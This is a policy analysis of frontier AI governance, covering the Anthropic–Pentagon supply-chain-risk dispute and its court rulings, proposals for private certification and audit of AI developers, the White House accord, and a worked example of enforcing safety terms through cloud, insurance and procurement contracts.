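A supplier's safety terms give little protection if it cannot afford to lose the customer. Anthropic faced this problem in 2026, when the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) demanded that it drop its last two restrictions on military use.

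American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By January 2026 the usage policy for the department's suppliers was already looser than the commercial one. It allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but still banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

Lin found that these two bans were "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not view the department's prompts, and it could not alter or shut down a model after delivering it.

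In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to accept a new term allowing it to employ Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law did not account for what AI could do with data about Americans. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

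On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told Amodei that the department had plenty of other suppliers and that none of them would have a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would declare the company a "supply chain risk", a label Congress created to keep sabotaged technology out of government systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. Lin later pointed out that the second threat implied the company was essential to national security rather than a danger to it.

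Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic. The formal designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk followed on 3 March. It was the first such designation applied to an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

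The department's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and to put the ban in all current and future contracts with defence companies. Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that the Justice Department described narrower limits in court, giving an assurance that defence contractors could still use Claude for other work.

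Anthropic estimated that the measures would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence-related clients, and reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. A merchant that can no longer accept cards is in a similar position, except that here a customer, rather than a card network, had the power to cut off the revenue.

### Two courts and two statutes

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the department had relied on two statutes. On 27 August, Lin ruled for the company on most of its claims in the California case. The statute in that case concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and she found no evidence that Anthropic would do so. She also held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand.

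Some of the evidence was awkward for the government. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, the official who had written the case against Anthropic emailed Amodei about a possible contract and said "I think we are very close here". Lin stressed that the department could still choose any supplier it liked. Her ruling protects Anthropic from punishment but does not oblige anyone to buy Claude on Anthropic's terms.

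The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, reached the opposite result on 25 September by two votes to one. The second statute, from 2018, is broader. The majority read it to cover "any person" who might "manipulate" a product, even with good intentions, so that it fails to perform a function, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas concluded that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

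The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower statute, but the two courts disagree about motive. Lin saw retaliation for speech, while the majority decided that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential.

Lin also emphasised that Anthropic has no switch to turn off a model it has delivered. The majority emphasised that Anthropic trains every new version, and reasoned that the department cannot keep using an old one forever. Both points seem right. A developer in Anthropic's position can't enforce its rule today, but it can shape or withhold the next version, which gives it some power over a customer that needs newer models.

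The department also cited an Anthropic executive's question to a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation abroad. Officials said this made them doubt that the software would keep working. Anthropic suggested that they had misunderstood, and Amodei had told the department before the designation that he had no objection to that use. A supplier can therefore look like a threat merely for asking how a customer uses its product, which is a problem for any safety term that depends on the supplier learning about that use.

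Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress was targeting deception and sabotage, not a company that openly enforces limits in its contract. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the defence secretary's demands or risk the same label. CCIA, a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, similarly argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling creates uncertainty for technology companies that sell to the military.

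The department also has a serious case. Thayer (2026), who filed a brief supporting the department, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier creates uncertainty in military operations if it keeps control over lawful uses of its technology. Elected governments, unlike AI companies, answer to voters for how they fight wars. That is a good argument for the department's right to buy from someone else, but a much weaker one for Hegseth's attempt to stop defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

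The department had another supplier to turn to. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei called the safeguards in that agreement "safety theater". Whether or not he was right, a customer that can choose between suppliers can look for the one with the weakest terms. A shop can't avoid the card security standard by switching card networks, because all the big ones require it.

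The dispute is unresolved. The California ruling set aside one designation, and Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was likely to appeal. The other designation remains in force, so the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear that case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to rehear it, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November.

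Anthropic still holds to the principle. Its November 2026 usage policy lets it tailor restrictions for certain government customers, but only if the remaining limits and safeguards are adequate "in Anthropic's judgment".

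## Proposals for private certification of frontier AI developers

Few of the contracts described so far govern how a frontier developer trains, tests or secures its models. Researchers, legislators and the White House have proposed ways for private bodies to set such rules or check compliance with them. The proposals differ most in what a developer would lose by refusing to take part, which ranges from nothing to its right to do business.

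| Proposal | Who writes the detailed rules | Who checks | What a developer loses by refusing | Who oversees the checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry consortium | Developers and security experts | Outside auditors | A certificate and some reputation | The consortium |
| Regulatory markets | Private regulators, to meet goals set by government | The same private regulators | It breaks the law | Government |
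| Optional certification with a safe harbor | Private bodies | The same private bodies | Protection from some lawsuits | Government |
| Required insurance | Insurers | Insurers | It breaks the law | Mainly the insurer's own risk of loss |
| Supervised self-regulation | An industry body, with an agency's approval | The industry body or outside auditors | It faces fines, suspension or a ban | A federal agency |
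| White House accord | Each company | An auditor the company hires | Nothing stated | A committee of the company's board |

### RAND's industry consortium

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, examines security rules in sectors including nuclear power, health care and payment cards. It outlines several ways to protect advanced AI systems from theft and tampering. One is to create an industry consortium called the Frontier AI Security Standards Organization.

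A developer that joined would register each model and send the consortium a self-assessment with its security documents. An outside auditor would then inspect the developer's security. A committee would read the results, decide whether to certify the model, and order any corrections. A developer that disagreed could take the dispute to a neutral panel.

The consortium would list certified models in a public registry and keep monitoring them. Developers would have to report security incidents and major changes to a model, either of which could lead to a new audit. A developer that did not meet the requirements would get a deadline to fix the problem. If it missed the deadline, the consortium could suspend or withdraw its certificate and publish a summary of the violations.

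Joining would be voluntary, but members would have to accept the consortium's decisions. Developers and security experts would sit on the committees, and government representatives could attend but not vote. One committee would write the standard and another would accredit the auditors. A developer would get a fairer appeal than a merchant does under the card rules.

Mitch and colleagues still rate the consortium medium-low on both the security it would achieve and the likelihood that developers would comply. They rate government-enforced standards high on both counts, and give a medium rating on both to a scheme that developers must join to sell to federal agencies. Cooperation between government and industry without a common standard gets a low rating.

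The ratings are informed guesses, because the researchers found too little public data to say which existing regimes produced the best security and interviewed relatively few current employees of AI developers. But the reasoning behind the low rating is sound. Developers can refuse to join, so the consortium has to avoid asking too much of them. It might end up with a standard that every developer accepts but that changes little, or one so strict that only developers who already meet it join.

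The consortium has some advantages. Developers' own engineers know which protections work and could update the rules quickly. RAND also expects the consortium to burden the industry less than government standards would.

### Does card security depend on government power?

Mitch and colleagues argue that the consortium would struggle because enforcing industry rules "still depends on government-authorized powers", which the AI industry lacks. Their examples are the card standard and the American electricity industry's reliability rules.

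The electricity example supports them. For years an industry group ran voluntary reliability rules, which some companies did not fully follow. The group asked for legal powers, and in 2005 Congress gave it the power to penalise companies.

The card industry enforces its security standard through contracts, with little government involvement. The restaurant company Landry's had to cover about $20 million in card charges under its contract, without any regulator's involvement, and only a few states have written parts of the standard into law. The RAND report describes the card industry as acting independently of government and enforcing its own standard. Its table of regimes lists a statute or government order for most of them, but not for the card standard.

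A weaker version of the claim is true, since every contract ultimately relies on courts. An AI consortium could use the courts too, but it would have no service to withhold. A shop that can't accept cards starts losing sales immediately, whereas a developer that loses its certificate can keep training and selling models unless a customer, cloud company or insurer requires one.

The medium-low rating therefore seems right, though for a different reason. A new law would help, but so would a few large buyers refusing to deal with uncertified developers.

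Government power can also lapse. The United States required high-risk chemical plants to protect themselves against terrorism, but the statute authorizing those rules expired in 2023, and the agency in charge can no longer enforce them. Even before then, an official review found that the government had not updated its cybersecurity guidance for those plants in more than a decade.

### Private regulators with a public licence

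*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes that governments require AI companies to buy oversight from licensed private regulators. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, one of the companies the plan would regulate. They first published the idea in December 2019.

Under their plan, the government decides what the rules must achieve but not how. It might set a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions for banks that use AI. Private regulators then compete to offer ways of meeting that goal. One could require banks to let its software sample their transactions automatically, while another could rely on written rules and inspections. The government licenses these regulators, audits their results and can refuse a licence to one that doesn't meet the goal.

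Legislators and agencies struggle to turn broad aims into technical requirements for a technology that changes so quickly. But if they leave the requirements to industry, companies make political choices, such as how much risk to the public is acceptable in return for faster innovation. Hadfield and Clark therefore want elected governments to make those choices and private firms to work out the technical details.

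They also expect private regulators to work internationally. A regulator could get licences in several countries, and one country could accept tests that a regulator had carried out in another. Developers would then not have to repeat similar tests for every government, though each government could still set its own goals.

The plan works best when the government can measure results. A bank approves many transactions a day, so an agency would soon notice if one regulator's clients had more fraud than another's. Catastrophes are much rarer. Suppose a strict regulator keeps each developer's risk of a catastrophe to 0.1% a year, while a lax one allows 1%. If each oversees five developers for ten years, the strict regulator has a 95% chance of seeing no catastrophes, but the lax one has about a 60% chance. The government would have to examine the regulators' methods, because it could learn very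 little from their records.

Thomas (2026) makes a related criticism in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*. The government would have to develop and run its own tests to know whether the private regulators' results are valid, which would duplicate much of the work it had hoped to delegate. Spot checks on a sample of tests might cost less, but the government would still need people who understood the tests. Hadfield and Clark accept that regulatory markets won't suit every situation.

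### Certification in return for a safe harbor

Hadfield and Clark would make oversight compulsory, whereas *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes rewarding developers who accept it. Government would authorise several private oversight bodies, and a developer could choose to join one. If the body confirmed that the developer met a heightened standard of care, the developer would get legal protection from some lawsuits, known as a safe harbor.

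The protection would cover lawsuits over customers' misuse of a model. For example, if a criminal used a certified developer's model to commit fraud, the victims could sue the criminal but generally not the developer. Ball would leave civil rights and consumer protection laws in force.

Ball would also certify the company rather than each model. Many laws apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, and he argues that such limits soon go out of date. Some did not cover a new generation of reasoning models that were clearly at the frontier, and developers now update their models almost every week. Certifying the company would cover its general approach to safety and all its models, including those it uses only internally.

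A safe harbor's value to a developer depends on how much the lawsuits it prevents would cost. Suppose certification costs $20 million a year. A developer that expects misuse lawsuits to cost it $30 million a year will join, but one that expects them to cost $5 million will stay out unless customers also value the certificate. Courts have had little time to decide when a developer is responsible for what its users do, so nobody can reliably estimate what the protection is worth.

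Victims would bear some of the losses under this arrangement. A person who lost money to the fraud might be unable to recover it from the criminal, and certification would shield the developer, the only other party worth suing. That could be a reasonable trade if certification prevented many such crimes, but a poor one if the checks were weak. Nevada offers a similar trade to merchants that follow the card standard.

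Ball's plan includes safeguards against private bodies that compete by being lenient. Thomas describes one safeguard in which a serious safety failure by one member could lead the government to withdraw its approval from the whole body, and all the other members would lose their protection. Careful developers would therefore have a reason to avoid a body that admitted careless ones.

Thomas points out that this pressure would be weak in a body with only a few members. The threat may also be hard to carry out. If three of the biggest developers belonged to one body, the government would have to expose all three to lawsuits for one company's mistake. The two innocent companies would have a strong argument for leniency.

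### From proposal to legislation

Ball was a fellow at Fathom, a nonprofit that has turned his plan into model legislation, according to AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. The private bodies in these bills are usually called independent verification organisations.

Fathom backed California's SB 813, which would have protected developers from some lawsuits if they met the standards of an approved private organisation. According to AI Frontiers, the state attorney general would have accredited the organisation. Thomas, writing in April while the bill was pending, described a new state commission that would license such organisations. The bill failed in the 2026 session.

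Connecticut went further in spring 2026, enacting an AI law that creates a multi-year pilot in which the state's consumer protection department may approve up to five verification organisations. Their certificates would help a company defend itself in court, but a judge could still hear evidence that the company had been careless, so victims would give up less than under a full safe harbor. Virginia has told a state commission to study the idea.

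In Congress, the main proposal is the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that two Republicans, Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, introduced in the House on 23 July. According to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026), it came out of a broader draft, the Great American AI Act. The bill would require the largest frontier developers to hire licensed verification organisations, which would audit the developers' risk management and report to federal officials. The audits would be compulsory, as in Hadfield and Clark's plan.

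Smaller developers would have fewer duties. The sponsors also want national rules to prevent a patchwork of state laws, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that OpenAI supports the bill. A developer that already pays for outside tests has some reason to want its competitors to do the same. The bill's prospects are unclear. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but that none had reached the floor by mid-September.

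### Would developers choose lenient referees?

AI Frontiers objects that developers would typically choose and pay the organisation that certifies them. That would create the same conflict of interest as in card security, where merchants pay for their own checks.

The conflict could be worse in AI because there are so few customers. A scanning service with thousands of merchants loses little if one leaves, but a verification organisation with four frontier developers as clients would lose a quarter of them if it upset one. It would also struggle to replace that client, since only a handful of companies train frontier models.

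Government licensing of these organisations would help only if the licensing body tested them itself. For example, it could ask two of them to audit the same developer without knowing about each other, and then compare their findings. Supporters can point to the government's power to shut down a lenient organisation, but the card industry's council has the same power over scanning companies, and approved scanners still passed a deliberately insecure shop.

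The government could also assign a verification organisation to each developer, much as critics of the domain name procedure want to take the choice of provider away from complainants. The developer would still pay, but it couldn't reward a lenient organisation with repeat business. Assignment would weaken the competition that Hadfield, Clark and Ball hope will produce better methods, though the government could assign more work to organisations that found more real problems.

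AI Frontiers favours requiring developers to buy liability insurance. A developer would still choose its insurer and might look for one that asked few questions. But an insurer that overlooked a serious danger would have to pay for the resulting harm, whereas a verification organisation might lose only a client. Compulsory cover would also apply to developers that would otherwise buy too little.

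Thomas doubts that insurers could cover a real catastrophe. He writes that the entire pool of private American nuclear insurers offers policies of only $500 million, less than the cover for a single commercial aircraft. The government provides another layer of insurance above that. Nuclear plants also have a federal regulator, and a body that the industry created after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 inspects them. Their safety record is therefore weak evidence of what insurance could achieve alone.

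A low limit also weakens the insurer's incentives. An insurer that sells a $500 million policy loses the same amount whether an accident costs $1 billion or $100 billion. It has a reason to make accidents less likely, but none to spend money on limiting the worst ones. A law could require a much higher limit, but insurers might then refuse to offer the policy, in which case the requirement would become a ban on frontier development.

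Thomas writes that cyber insurers failed for decades to make their customers more secure, then succeeded in recent years by requiring basic measures such as a second login check and prompt software updates. He concludes that insurance can end the worst practices but is less likely to discover the best ones. Insurance would still be useful if some frontier developers lacked basic protections, but insurers have much less experience of judging whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

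### Self-regulation under a federal agency

Thomas, a Harvard law student, wants AI companies to follow the example of American stockbrokers. Brokerage firms must join the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces many of the rules for its more than 3,000 members. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, approves the rules, can change them, and requires most of FINRA's directors to come from outside the industry.

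FINRA funds its $1.3 billion budget with fees from its members. It inspects firms, investigates complaints and can fine, suspend or permanently ban brokers. A broker can appeal within FINRA, then to the Securities and Exchange Commission and finally to a federal court, while a merchant has no comparable way to appeal under the card rules.

Congress would create a similar system for AI by setting up a new agency and requiring every developer above a certain size to join an industry body. Thomas suggests that this body be the Frontier Model Forum, a voluntary group that included most major American developers when he wrote in April 2026. Each member would have a seat on the board, alongside independent directors approved by the agency.

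In his example, a new model scores above a set limit on a test of whether it could help with biological weapons. The developer must then run more safety tests and submit the results before release. If the results are inadequate, the developer has to fix the problem or keep the model off the market. If it releases the model anyway, the industry body can suspend the model and impose a fine, and the agency can sue if the body does nothing.

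Compulsory membership would stop a developer from looking for a more lenient certifier. It would also make caution less of a competitive disadvantage. Thomas quotes Anthropic's explanation that it dropped a safety commitment because unilateral promises made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". If every developer had to run the same tests, none would lose customers by waiting for the results. A law requiring membership could also let competitors agree on safety rules without breaking antitrust law.

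An AI body modeled on FINRA could replace an outdated test faster than Congress could amend a statute. FINRA's minor rule changes take effect as soon as it publishes them, though the Securities and Exchange Commission has 60 days to reverse them. Larger changes usually take a few months and require public comment.

FINRA also has a record of failures. Bernard Madoff ran an enormous fraud from within the industry it regulated, and critics complain that FINRA is too secretive and keeps the fines it collects. Thomas argues that an AI body would be easier to supervise because it would have perhaps a dozen members. But a dozen powerful companies, each with a board seat, could easily coordinate against the public interest. The independent directors would need a majority and their own technical staff, or they would depend on the members to explain what the rules meant.

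Thomas is less worried that the biggest companies would use the rules to keep out competitors, since a new developer already needs billions of dollars for computing power. That argument applies to the cost of compliance, but rules can exclude companies in other ways. For example, if the members all used the same method to control their models, requiring it could shut out a developer with a better one.

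The plan needs an act of Congress. Thomas thinks it could pass because people worried about safety would get enforceable rules, while the industry would help write them and get national standards in place of state laws. That may be optimistic, since both sides would still have to agree on who sat on the board. A separate agency with the final say would at least avoid Michael Froomkin's complaint about ICANN, that the government had handed public power to a private group.

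### Voluntary consensus standards

Mueller and Yoo would rely on voluntary consensus standards instead of compulsory membership. The bodies that write such standards generally let any interested party join their committees, try to stop one group from dominating, and allow appeals. A developer can adopt the resulting standard, use a competing one, or ignore both.

This freedom makes it easier to replace a bad rule. In 2025, when Mitch and colleagues wrote, the International Organization for Standardization and the US government's standards institute were reportedly already working on security standards for AI. Insurers, customers and legislators could later require one of these standards, so a voluntary standard may be a useful first step towards a binding one.

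But an open committee can be slow, and it is often less balanced than its rules suggest because companies can pay people to attend for years and most charities can't. Thomas notes that most participants in the private bodies that write technical standards for the EU's AI Act come from industry. Hadfield and Clark object that such bodies end up deciding questions of values. For example, engineering can only partly settle how much help a model should give biologists when the same answers might help a terrorist.

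A voluntary standard also relies on the market to penalize developers that refuse certification. A hospital may choose a certified model to avoid harming its patients. It has less reason to pay extra for a model whose weights are better protected from foreign spies, since a theft would mostly harm other people.

### What should an audit prove?

Most of these proposals depend on audits, but an audit can mean anything from a week spent reading documents to permanent access to a company's systems. In January 2026 Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, and colleagues proposed four levels of assurance for frontier AI audits. The lowest is a time-limited audit of particular systems, and the highest involves continuous checks designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor.

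The levels would help anyone who relies on a certificate. A customer, for example, could ask for the second level instead of trying to judge a long, heavily redacted report. The levels could also stop a developer from presenting a quick review as a thorough one.

Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a baseline for frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them. This is realistic because the highest levels need methods that don't fully exist yet. But a developer could then meet the baseline with an audit that relied partly on what the developer said about itself. An auditor who sees only the models and documents a developer chooses to show may miss a more dangerous model that it uses internally.

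There is good evidence that companies need some outside check. The US Department of Defense once let its contractors confirm their own compliance with its cybersecurity rules. Mitch and colleagues report that when officials audited a sample in 2019, they found contractors that lacked two-factor authentication and protected sensitive information poorly. The department now requires independent assessments of many contractors. American health regulators also relied mainly on self-assessment at first, then found widespread violations when they began auditing.

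These examples support moving from self-assessment to an outside audit. They are weaker evidence for each further step, because a missing login check is much easier to find than a dangerous ability in a model.

### Clouds, investors and customers as enforcers

*Governing Through the Cloud*, a March 2024 paper by Lennart Heim and colleagues, proposed that companies that rent out computing power act as intermediaries between governments and AI developers. These cloud companies would secure their systems, keep records of very large training runs, verify what customers were doing and cut off those that broke the rules. They can often tell that a customer is training a large model from the amount and pattern of computing power it uses, without reading its data.

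President Biden had already directed the Commerce Department, in a 2023 executive order on AI, to propose rules requiring cloud companies to report when foreign customers trained very large models. The department published a proposal in January 2024, but President Trump revoked Biden's order a year later, removing the main basis for those reports.

A scheme based on cloud companies would also miss some of the biggest developers. Google, Meta and SpaceX's xAI have their own large data centres, so they would mostly have to report on themselves. The scheme would have more effect on developers that rent computing power, such as Anthropic, although some of Anthropic's cloud suppliers are also its investors.

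In October 2026 another proposal extended the idea to more of the companies that developers depend on. Funders, insurers, cloud companies and customers would all make supervision a condition of doing business with a frontier developer. This would need no new statute, because each could add the condition to its own contracts. A developer that refused supervision might find one investor or cloud company willing to ignore the condition, but it would have trouble replacing every company that enforced it.

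It is hard to get anyone to be the first to require supervision. An investor that insists on it may lose the deal to one that doesn't, while everyone shares the benefits of a safer model. If competing investors or cloud companies agreed to refuse business to an unsupervised developer, the developer could accuse them of an illegal boycott.

Charging unsupervised developers more interest may be easier to enforce than refusing to lend to them. Suppose a developer has borrowed $10 billion and supervision would cost it $40 million a year. If the lender charged an extra half a percentage point for going unsupervised, the developer would owe another $50 million a year in interest, so accepting supervision would be cheaper. The lender wouldn't have to turn down the business, but it would need to believe that supervision made the loan safer, and a competitor could still offer a lower rate.

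### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a one-page voluntary agreement at the White House. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

Under the accord, each company is to set up "robust internal controls", hire an independent outside auditor to assess whether they work, and form a board committee to review the auditors' reports. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reported that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had previously promised to. The signatories left open the possibility of turning the steps into law later.

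The accord had no deadlines at first. On 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed to hire an auditor and form an internal safety team by 31 December. They must also announce a plan for technical controls by then. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, one aim of the controls is to ensure that models do not "access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Each company promised to have minimum internal standards for the controls by 31 January 2027, and to aim for its board committee to meet by then.

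An auditor may therefore start work a month before the company has finished the standards the auditor is supposed to check. Each company writes its own standards and chooses its own auditor, so two companies could both pass while meeting very different requirements. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors also have no deadline to finish. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor who has not yet examined anything.

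The accord provides no penalty for a company that doesn't hire an auditor. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (The News International, 2026) reported that it states no consequences for companies that ignore it. Neither customers nor the other companies that signed have an obvious way to sue.

The government might still put pressure on a company by criticising it in public, refusing to buy its products or asking Congress for a law. Its task force warned in October that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" when it told developers to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). But on the day he signed the accord, Trump promised not to limit the development of AI, which makes a severe punishment for a missed deadline less believable.

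The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) helps lead the task force (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The agency may have a stronger tool because it can act against companies that deceive consumers. It has used this power against businesses that broke their published privacy promises. A developer that advertised an independent audit and never had one might face a similar case. The FTC would probably need to show that the claim mattered to customers, and its case would be much weaker against a company that hired a lenient auditor or openly announced that it was leaving the accord.

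## How the three models compare and how far they fit frontier AI

Card networks, app stores and ICANN each control a service that other people need, but they differ in how they check compliance and what they do about violations.

| | Card security | App stores | Domain disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint | Card acceptance | App distribution, especially on iPhones | Domain registration |
| Rule-writer | A council that the founding card networks own | Apple or Google | ICANN |
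| Checker | The merchant itself, or a scanner or assessor it pays | The store's software and reviewers | A panel, but only if a trademark owner complains |
| Penalty | Charges through the bank, and possible loss of card acceptance | Rejection, removal or a closed account | Loss of the name |
| Appeal | To the network, through the bank | To the store; in the EU, also to an outside body whose rulings do not bind it | To a national court, if its law allows |
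| Who bears the harm | Mostly card issuers, then the merchants they recover from | Customers, and outsiders such as people in faked photos | Trademark owners and deceived customers; honest registrants if a panel is wrong |
| Speed of revision | Slow, with years to adopt major changes | Fast, whenever the company chooses | Very slow, with no full review since 1999 |

### What made the rules enforceable

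In all three regimes, the enforcer can act without a court order and leave the other side to sue, so delay hurts the party that objects. A bank withholds a merchant's card takings, a store removes an app, and a registrar changes the record of who holds a domain name.

The enforcer can also usually lose the offender without much harm to itself. A card network is barely affected by the loss of one shop, and Apple has millions of other developers. Large offenders got milder treatment. Global Payments kept processing cards after its breach, and Apple negotiated over Grok although it had removed Telegram at once.

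Enforcement also works better when victims know what happened and can complain. Banks report card fraud because they lose money to it, and trademark owners pay to bring their own cases. Someone whose photo ends up in a "nudify" app may never find out, which is perhaps one reason the app stores needed a watchdog group to find so many of those apps.

Mitch and colleagues identify four things that a security regime needs: a capable organisation in charge, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance, and penalties. They found that companies comply less when any of the four is weak. The card and app regimes have strong penalties but much weaker verification. Approved scanners passed a shop full of planted flaws, and app reviewers missed apps that anyone could find by searching the store. Domain panels have an easier task, because each one judges a single name from the documents submitted to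 it. Of the four, verification would be the hardest to provide for frontier AI, and it is also the one that card networks and app stores do worst.

### What is different about frontier AI

There are few frontier developers and few suppliers of their computing power, so neither side can easily replace the other. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic alone made computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. A supplier would lose far more by suspending a customer of that size than Visa would by expelling a shop. The small number of developers does make inspections easier, since an assessor could spend months at each one, which no one could do for millions of merchants.

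Some suppliers also own shares in the developers or compete with them, and Google does both with Anthropic. An investor has a reason to overlook a developer's violations, while a competitor has a reason to exaggerate them or to use an inspection to learn about the developer's next model. An independent assessor who told the supplier only whether the developer had passed would reduce the risks from competitors, but an investor would still have a reason to overlook violations.

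The recovery charge a card network collects goes to its member banks. But many of the people a dangerous AI model might harm are not party to any of the contracts, so a cloud company that ignores a violation may never pay for the harm.

Some of the harm would also be permanent. A bank can replace a stolen card and a court can return a domain name, but nobody can take back a model's weights once thieves have copied them. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* that older high-risk industries improved by learning from accidents, which may not be possible if the first accident is a catastrophe. Card security relies heavily on large charges after a theft, a method that suits risks a company can survive and learn from.

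App stores review apps before release, but dangerous work on a frontier model can happen earlier, during training or internal tests. A developer may also keep its most capable model for its own use, and a release review would miss that model.

There is also less agreement about what a developer should have to prove. Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria from established risk management. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many frameworks used words such as "severe" without a measurable threshold, or used "may consider" when describing important steps.

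Those scores measure what companies promise in writing, not what they do. The benchmark comes from an earlier paper that shares an author with the study, and a different benchmark might produce higher scores. But the vague language is a problem under any benchmark, because an assessor cannot fail a company for breaking a promise to "consider" something.

Finally, a cloud contract cannot reach developers that rely on their own data centres. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that rules for cloud companies should also cover computing power that companies supply to themselves. A statute could do that, but a contract could not, because it needs a second party. The paper also warns that developers might move to countries with weaker oversight. A chip maker's contracts could reach some companies that own their data centres, although the chip maker loses much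 of its power over them once it has delivered the chips.

### A cloud contract with a safety clause

Suppose a developer rents computing power from a cloud company for $6 billion a year. All figures here are invented. The cloud company adds a clause that requires the developer to protect its model weights, monitor risky experiments and let an outside assessor test each new model for dangerous capabilities. Compliance costs the developer $300 million a year. If the developer breaks the clause, the assessor has a 30% chance of catching it.

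If the cloud company charged $200 million for a violation, the developer's expected loss would be only $60 million, so it would save money by ignoring the clause. The charge would have to exceed $1 billion to deter the developer.

An American court might refuse to enforce a charge that high. Card networks can defend their recovery charges as compensation for banks in the network. This clause mainly protects people outside the contract, and the cloud company's own losses might be small. The company might do better to raise its prices and offer a large discount for compliance. A developer that broke the clause would then lose a discount instead of paying a penalty, though a court could still treat the two as the same.

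A one-month suspension of the developer's training would be a much stronger threat. If the suspension cost the developer $2 billion, the expected loss would be $600 million, twice the cost of compliance. But the cloud company would lose $100 million in profit during that month. It also owns $40 billion of the developer's shares, and a 2.5% fall in their price would cost it another $1 billion. Ignoring the violation would cost it perhaps $100 million in lawsuits and lost trust, so it would rather do that, and the developer can work that out.

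Suppose an insurer and a government department that buys the developer's models put the same standard in their own contracts, and they all rely on the same assessor.

| Action | Developer's loss | Enforcer's loss if it acts | Enforcer's loss if it ignores the violation | Credible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company imposes a charge | $200 million | $20 million | $100 million | Yes |
| Cloud company suspends training for a month | $2 billion | $1.1 billion | $100 million | No |
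| Insurer withdraws cover | $400 million | $20 million | $80 million | Yes |
| Department stops buying for six months | $800 million | $100 million | $300 million | Yes |

The insurer charges $40 million a year for $1 billion of cover. If the developer complies, there is a 2% chance of a full claim, so the insurer expects a $20 million profit. A violation raises the chance to 10% and turns the expected profit into an expected loss of $60 million, so the insurer would rather drop the developer than keep insuring it.

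None of the three credible penalties alone would deter the developer. Together they would cost it $1.4 billion, and the expected loss of $420 million is more than it saves by breaking the rules, so the cloud company would never have to suspend the developer.

Adding more cloud companies would help only in part. If all of the developer's suppliers had the same clause, the developer could not avoid a suspension by moving its work from one to another. But each supplier that owned shares in the developer would still lose money by suspending it.

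They could instead let the assessor order a suspension under a rule they fixed in advance. Stock exchanges similarly stop trading after prices fall by a set amount, an example Rosenbacke and colleagues also use. The cloud company and the developer could still agree to waive the rule, unless the contract gave someone else, such as the insurer, a right to enforce it.

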